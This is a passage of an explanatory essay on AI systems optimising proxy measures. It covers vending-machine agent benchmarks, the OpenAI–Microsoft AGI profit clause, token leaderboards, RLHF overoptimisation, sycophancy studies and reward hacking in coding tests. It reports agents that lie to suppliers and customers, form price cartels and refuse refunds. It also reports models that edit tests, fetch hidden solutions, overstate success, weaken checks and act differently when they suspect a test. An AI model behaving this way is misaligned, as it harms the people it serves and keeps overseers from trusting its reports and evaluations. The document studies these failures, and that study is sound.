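This is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict which pitch people will find more persuasive, but it isn't evidence about benefit, because nobody received a product. A real customer who orders a silicone case and gets a plastic one can return it and write an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented claims, which could reduce the problem. They also point out that AI assistants may soon do people's shopping, in which case a simulated customer would closely resemble the real one.

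### Running a vending machine for profit

*Vending-Bench* (2025), in which customers can complain, originally tested whether an AI agent could run a simple business for a long time without losing track of what it was doing. In one early run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as if it had closed the business, then sent an emergency email about "Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination".

*Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go bankrupt, and customers may ask for refunds at any time. Andon Labs tells the agent to maximise profits and its bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end. The company made the scoring explicit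 to give agents a precise target.

In an "arena" version, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that all the agents charge at least $2.15 for drinks they were buying for $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Water sales at the machine run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol asked the simulated management, which never intervened in anything, to fine or disqualify Opus.

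While a price floor like this holds, a tourist who would pay $2 for a drink goes without one that cost the seller $1.50. Sellers' profits can rise while customers benefit less. Sol broke its agreement with the cartel by undercutting its price, which saved customers one cent a bottle.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a separate business simulation, while Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. In one arena run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation",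 and later considered presenting a pricing agreement as "market stabilization".

Refusing refunds was a simpler way to keep money. In February, Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds, according to Inc. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, despite its better record on cartels. In a real shop, refusing refunds might drive customers away. Andon Labs lists price, season, weather and day of the week among the things that affect sales in the simulation, but doesn't mention the seller's reputation. If reputation has no effect, refusing refunds is the correct way to follow the instructions.

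The table compares five of the models on profit and conduct. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure available or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Joined cartels, invented supplier bids, ignored refund complaints |
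| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but avoided cartels |

The most profitable agent never lied, so the simulation doesn't require dishonesty. Nor does bad behaviour reliably raise profits. Opus 5.5 once told a new supplier that its old one had charged about 21% less than it really had, yet still finished below the others in the table. Honesty doesn't guarantee high profits either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception that earlier Claude models had shown, apart from some price-fixing, but the model earned much less than they had. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

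The final balance is therefore weak evidence of how an agent earned it. GPT-6 Sol made 93 per cent as much as Astra for an eighth of the running cost. A company choosing by score and cost would probably pick Sol, and it could not learn about the lies from either number.

After testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic advised taking more care than with earlier models when telling it to pursue a single narrow objective, according to Claudius Papirus in *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*. That is sensible, but a better prompt may not be enough. El and Zou's models had instructions to stay truthful, and training still made most of them slightly less truthful.

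It is also unclear how far behaviour in the simulation carries over to real businesses. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". By November, its successor Fable 5.2 recalled reading about the benchmark and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and customer complaints were tests. It placed small orders, missed wholesale prices and came twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Its low score may be due as much to this suspicion as to a lack of business sense.

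Andon Labs has since used real money in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where AI agents invent their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. Three leading models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November. The rules required easy refunds and banned cold outreach. All 15 businesses lost money (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Other businesses found a few customers but spent more to get them. Three days is very little time to build a business, so the easiest way to do well on profit was to do almost nothing for anyone.

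### A profit figure in place of general intelligence

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly used profit as a proxy for *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, which is even harder to measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under the companies' partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself.

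OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to deny it for as long as possible. The charter's definition leaves open questions such as which work counts and how much better than humans a system has to be, but a contract needs a test that an outsider can apply when the two sides disagree.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft recognised AGI only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this profit condition as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Willison (2026) traces the clause's history in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

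The $100 billion figure makes little sense as a measure of intelligence. A very popular but limited product could earn that much, while a generally intelligent system might earn nothing if competitors offered similar ones at cost. The figure is more reasonable as a contract term, because it came from what OpenAI owed its investors. In effect, Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay those investors in full. But the test wasn't completely checkable, because it depended on whether the systems were *able* to generate the profits, which the companies could dispute before the money arrived.

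In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI confirmed that Microsoft's exclusive rights would continue until AGI, except that its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 at the latest. The panel could in principle have judged directly whether a system was AGI instead of relying on a proxy, but according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*, the companies didn't disclose who would serve on it or how they would choose the members.

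A new agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2026 mostly replaced the concept of AGI with dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. Dates are easy to check, and the companies no longer have to agree on what general intelligence is to work out what each owes.

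### Ranking employees by the AI they use

The companies that buy AI also struggle to measure its benefits. Early in 2026, several encouraged staff to use as many *tokens* as possible. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and AI companies charge for. IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* traces the practice partly to pressure for a return on AI spending when companies had no established way to measure what the tools achieved. Token counts were easy to get, but they measure how much AI employees use rather than what they produce.

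An employee at Meta independently built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", which ranked more than 85,000 workers by AI token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". People started competing over tokens without a manager having to make them a target. Munis (2026) reported that employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some left AI agents running for hours to climb the ranking. The top user's 281 billion tokens could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

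The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the people at the top of Meta's leaderboard were producing wasteful, throwaway work, as anyone could see from their prompts. A developer also blamed some outages on careless AI-generated code. Meta dropped the leaderboard after criticism on social media. Amazon managers told staff that token use wouldn't affect their performance reviews, but employees worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). A later Fortune article (2026) says that Amazon and Meta scrapped their tracking after employees had set bots to work on useless tasks. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, reportedly asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI."

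*Tokenmaxxing*, by Generative AI for Curious People, describes how Salesforce gave engineers minimum targets for spending on AI tokens and a desktop widget that updated their usage every fifteen minutes. Employees didn't pay for the tokens they chose to use, so heavy use didn't show that the results were worth the price. The AI companies still counted the wasted tokens as sales.

DORA, a research programme on software teams, thinks the rankings can push people to learn tools they would otherwise ignore. That seems plausible for someone who has never used an AI agent, but much less so for someone already using billions of tokens. DORA still warns against reducing productivity to a single measure of activity. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, considers the reports about Meta and Uber overstated and blames poor incentives that it didn't find at other organisations.

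Many companies have since moved from encouraging token use to limiting it. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then introduced a cap. SemiAnalysis found that budgets are now normal, ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Employees are finding ways around these limits too, for instance by shifting work to Microsoft's Copilot, which their employers pay for by subscription.

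## User approval in place of good answers

Companies that build language models ask people which answers they prefer, which is a more direct way to judge quality than counting tokens. They use these preferences to test models and to train them through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. This training rewards whatever people approve of, which is usually a good answer but can also be flattery or a mistake that nobody noticed.

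### How comparisons become a reward

A chatbot begins as a base model, which can only continue a text. Its developers first train it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. Then they collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. This is easier than scoring each answer out of ten.

A reward model learns from these choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. Developers usually assume that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

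P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the reward model gives a 50 per cent chance that an annotator will prefer A. If A is one point ahead, the chance is 73 per cent, and at two points it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. If 73 annotators in 100 prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer should end up about one point ahead.

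Finally, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. No person has to read these answers, so training can use far more of them than annotators could judge.

This procedure uses annotators' approval as a proxy for the quality of an answer, and the reward model's prediction as a proxy for that approval. Even if the annotators judged perfectly, the reward model could still mispredict their approval, because it is trained on only a sample of their choices. A model that predicted approval perfectly would still reward a confident wrong answer if the annotators approved of it.

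### Measuring overoptimisation

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model's predictions of human judgements. Their experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* needed more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels and optimised language models against these smaller models. They used the gold model's scores to check whether the answers had really improved.

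The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Researchers measure how far this moves the model from its original behaviour by the KL divergence, for which the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. For n = 1,000 this gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 units, known as nats. For n = 60,000 it gives about 10, so sixty times as much work adds only four nats.

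Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though researchers had assumed in many papers that it was the exact value. In the extreme case where a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of 1,000 copies changes nothing, so the true distance is zero.

As Gao and colleagues increased the pressure, the gold score rose and then fell, while the small reward models' scores kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

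best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. It returns to its starting value at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion. Best-of-n is fairly safe in practice partly because overdoing it takes so much computation. Reinforcement learning can go much further from the original model. In summarisation and similar tasks, it typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

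Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked higher. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. Using a larger language model made surprisingly little difference to overoptimisation. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the only two sizes tested.

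Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

These curves show only the gap between predicted and actual approval. If annotators prefer an answer that merely looks right, that preference counts as correct in the experiment. Answer quality could therefore start to fall earlier than the curves suggest.

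### Penalties, ensembles and more data

Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model raised the small reward model's score at a given distance but didn't improve the gold score. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Another approach is to score each answer with an *ensemble* of reward models and trust the score less when they disagree. A pessimistic adjustment similarly lowers a score that rests on little evidence. Both can reduce the harm from overoptimisation, according to the literature review in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). But an ensemble, like an average of several proxies, keeps any errors that its members share.

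Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but overoptimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for the length of answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

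More human feedback helps slowly. Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even if every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit that the data impose by only 38 per cent. They recommend letting K grow no faster than the logarithm of M. A formula of this shape fitted their experiments very well, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

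### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call such excessive agreement or praise *sycophancy*.

OpenAI published a fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model handled memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

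An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user reactions, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user reactions make up 10 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though nobody decided to reward flattery and the main signal still scores the honest answer 0.2 higher.

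The update then generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, but none of the tests in the release process tracked sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this result was weak evidence of quality for a model that had just learned from the same kind of ratings.

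Some of the expert testers, who try each new model by hand, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the numbers showed that users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

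OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. The sycophancy tests will mostly catch repeats of this failure. Giving testers' impressions more weight could catch others, but only if managers are willing to delay a model that users seem to love.

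### Training on users' reactions

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied that signal by itself in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, in repeated rounds on positive and negative ratings from simulated users.

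In one setting the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had worked. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rated it well if it supported them. The chatbot began to encourage them within a few rounds.

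Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 per cent of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, but it still gave everyone else appropriate advice, so its average behaviour looked fine.

Mixing in ordinary safety training hardly reduced the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model switched to talking people out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

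The experiments show that a small minority of users who reward harmful answers can be enough to teach a model to treat that minority badly. Language models played the users, so the experiments can't show how often real people reward such answers.

Approval ratings are also not the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Base models seldom dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so to some extent. That later training includes imitating good answers as well as learning from preferences. Training models to answer warmly can also increase sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* asked models the same questions with and without a user's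 mistaken belief, to separate sycophancy from ordinary errors.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had blamed the person asking, the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

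In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. For half of them the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for the other half it disapproved. Those who got the endorsement felt 25 per cent more strongly that they were in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In related experiments with invented quarrels, the effects were larger, and telling participants that the advice came from an AI didn't weaken the effects.

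Criticism from the other chatbot could account for part of the gap, so the comparison makes it hard to tell what caused the harm. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because they found that people often read a neutral answer as approval.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did use a neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the effect in the earlier study came from the criticism, although the two teams asked somewhat different questions.

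They also found a slower effect in a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either talked to one of three chatbots about personal matters every other day or had no chatbot. At the end, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent just as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, but it appeared after only three weeks.

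### How current chatbots score

In the newest comparison, *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four widely used models posts from the same Reddit forum. They counted how often a model validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's account of events. They also presented quarrels once from each side and counted how often a model told both parties they had done nothing wrong. The table combines all four measures.

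| Model | Sycophantic in the consumer app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Researchers nearly always test models through the developer interface, so they have probably underestimated the sycophancy that most people encounter in apps. One reason the apps are more sycophantic may be that companies give them extra instructions to be warm and supportive, but the experiment can't confirm this. DeepSeek's model was an exception, as it cleared both sides of a quarrel of blame 82.3 per cent of the time through the developer interface and 43.0 per cent in the app.

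A high score doesn't always mean a bad answer, because someone who behaved badly may still deserve a gentle reply. Telling both sides of a dispute that they did nothing wrong is harder to defend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models, which may behave differently.

Open flattery seems to have declined since the GPT-4o update. Klem and Peters cite an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues that rated overt praise on a scale up to 3. ChatGPT averaged 1.66 with GPT-4o and 0.78 with GPT-5. But ChatGPT's high score in the table suggests that less obvious forms of sycophancy are still common.

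A sycophancy score is itself a proxy, and different tests can give opposite results. Gemini was the most sycophantic model on a test of whether models give in on factual questions, and the least sycophantic on the benchmark that Klem and Peters adapted.

Claude's measured rate of sycophancy also varies widely with the method. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 real conversations in which people wanted advice. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. These figures are lower than the other study's 63.8 per cent partly because many of that study's posts came from people whom the forum had blamed, whereas most people who ask for advice haven't done anything wrong. Anthropic also used its own model to judge the conversations.

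Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of conversations where people pushed back and 9 per cent of the rest. Anthropic created artificial conversations about relationships with this kind of pressure and trained its next models on them, with another copy of Claude grading the answers against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the whole improvement to these conversations.

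### Usage and retention

Cheng and colleagues argue that AI companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it brings people back. Their participants were 13 per cent more inclined to return to a chatbot that had agreed with them, and rated its answers as better. Williams and colleagues also point out that companies have a commercial reason to train on satisfaction or engagement, since this can increase use.

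The companies describe their aims differently. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should help people explore ideas and make decisions, and Anthropic says that Claude should avoid "fostering excessive engagement". Their actions partly support this. OpenAI withdrew an update that its test users had liked, and Anthropic trained its models to agree less. Honest chatbots may not fail commercially either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three chatbots, 54.6 per cent wanted most to continue with the sycophantic one, while 45.4 per cent preferred the neutral one or the one that challenged them.

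OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the measures in its A/B tests. A company that chooses between versions partly by how much people use them can end up selecting for engagement without setting a target for it. The effect depends on how much weight usage gets in the decision, which OpenAI didn't disclose. The evidence for a commercial incentive is good, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI wanted a more flattering model.

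Selecting chatbots for engagement could reward them for endorsing delusions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions that develop during chatbot use, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that people keep talking for longer when a chatbot endorses their delusions. The cause could also run the other way, since people deeply absorbed in a delusion may write more and so get more endorsement. Ratings have a similar problem. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found rare cases where the chatbot undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people at first rated the conversations positively.

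Kleinberg and colleagues suggested that the decision to open a social media app reveals more about its value than the length of a visit does. This signal works less well for advice, because people may not realise that they were badly advised. While someone who scrolls for too long often regrets it the same evening, a person who wrongly concludes that a quarrel was all their sister's fault may feel well advised and come back.

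OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same weakness. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot and consistently rated its conversations as more helpful than those with the other two chatbots. A satisfaction survey at the end would have favoured it. Anthropic has suggested interviewing people some time after Claude advises them, to learn what they did with the advice.

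## Passing tests in place of working software

It can take months to find out whether a chatbot's advice was any good. Code is quicker to check, because programmers routinely write *tests*, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. To train a model with these tests, AI companies copy a real software project, give the model a problem that the project's programmers once solved, and reward it if its solution passes. This method is cheap, needs no annotators or reward model, and is unaffected by flattery.

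The goal is software that does what people need, but the proxy is passing tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought of. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they turned to reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as software development.

### A function that passes three tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The tests check 1900 (no), 2023 (no) and 2024 (yes). The table shows three functions that pass, and their answers for two years the tests leave out.

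| What the function checks | Tests passed | Answer for 2000 | Answer for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 3 of 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 3 of 3 | No (wrong) | Yes |
| Whether the year is 2024 | 3 of 3 | No (wrong) | No (wrong) |

The second function is an honest mistake. The third returns the expected answers without applying any leap year rule. All three earn the full reward, so training makes whichever one the model wrote more likely. The leap year rule is easy, so a model would probably write it anyway. But on a problem the model can't solve, returning the expected answers may be the only way it earns a reward.

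An agent that can edit files and run commands can also change the tests, tamper with the program that calculates the score, or look for a copy of the solution. Extra tests that the model can't see, say for 2000 and 2028, would catch both of the bad functions above. But *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added little once a second language model was checking for cheating, at least in clear-cut cases.

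### How often models cheat

METR, an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The model cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and roughly 30 per cent on another. On the second set it could see the whole scoring program, which may have both suggested cheating and made it easier. METR found cheating by inspecting suspiciously high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On an older model, each method missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates are probably higher.

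Unlike the program that drove a boat in circles, which had no concept of a race, o3 could apparently recognise that it was cheating, at least some of the time. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Cheating on these tests also brought o3 no reward, because the scores weren't used in its training. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that similar tricks had been rewarded during training.

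Asking o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results for one task, with 20 runs for each wording. The model planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat", and 95 per cent when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the differences could be due to chance, but none of the wordings came close to stopping the cheating.

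In ordinary tasks it can be hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering the tests for problems from two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. In the leap year example, a test might require the code to treat 2023 as a leap year. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions rather than the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating.

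When the researchers changed one expected answer per task, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of those based on short programming puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks, such as recognising a test and returning the expected answer.

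Zhong and colleagues also looked for ways to reduce the cheating. The table shows GPT-5's results on tasks with two tests that contradict each other.

| Change | Based on | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Short puzzles | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | Software projects | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Software projects | 54% | 9% |

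The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. This may be why they worked better on the puzzles than the requests to o3 did, since those requests forbade cheating without offering an alternative. But the option to stop reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero for the models tested, but they then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

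GPT-5's rate of 76 per cent came from tasks it could pass only by cheating, so it is not an estimate of how often the model cheats in everyday work. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on solvable tasks, though these came from cybersecurity rather than ordinary programming. The average pass rate was 41.5 per cent, but the models solved only 26.1 per cent of the tasks without cheating. Explicit bans and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although they made four models cheat more.

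### Newer models

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested leading models in November on programming problems they hadn't seen before, in an environment where the answers couldn't leak. Nearly all of the models looked for the answers anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. They searched the project's history for the official fix, and some then searched the rest of the computer for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests.

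Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak the answer. That fits the pattern but is hard to confirm without access to the training. A model might also work out on the spot that finding a fix is quicker than writing one. A working programmer who found an official fix would be right to use it, but here it counts as cheating because the task is supposed to teach or measure the ability to write the fix.

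A model can earn a large part of its score by looking up the answers. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. An auditing model classified 63 per cent of the successful runs as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

The newest comparison, the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent each, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.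 The margins of error are wide (1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5), but they can't explain the gap between the first three models and the last two.

A model may have a low cheating rate partly because it has recognised the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent, although the two had tied in Gray Swan's test. In one scenario, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when the prompt mentioned that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, while its predecessor's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a few days' work on a single scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it fits with Fable 5.2's behaviour in the vending machine simulation, where it suspected that customer complaints were tests.

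Evidence from real use avoids this problem. Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce examined transcripts of people's coding sessions. It found high rates of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work, and rated nearly 2 per cent of the transcripts as severe.

### What maintainers would accept

Code can pass every test without any cheating and still be bad. In open-source projects, volunteers called *maintainers* read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the software. They care whether a change works, but also whether it breaks something else and whether the next person can understand it.

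METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by AI models for 95 tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI has since said is no longer useful. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. An earlier METR comparison used only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the changes. The human solutions to those tasks were longer, however, averaging over 500 lines compared with about 17 in the 2026 study.

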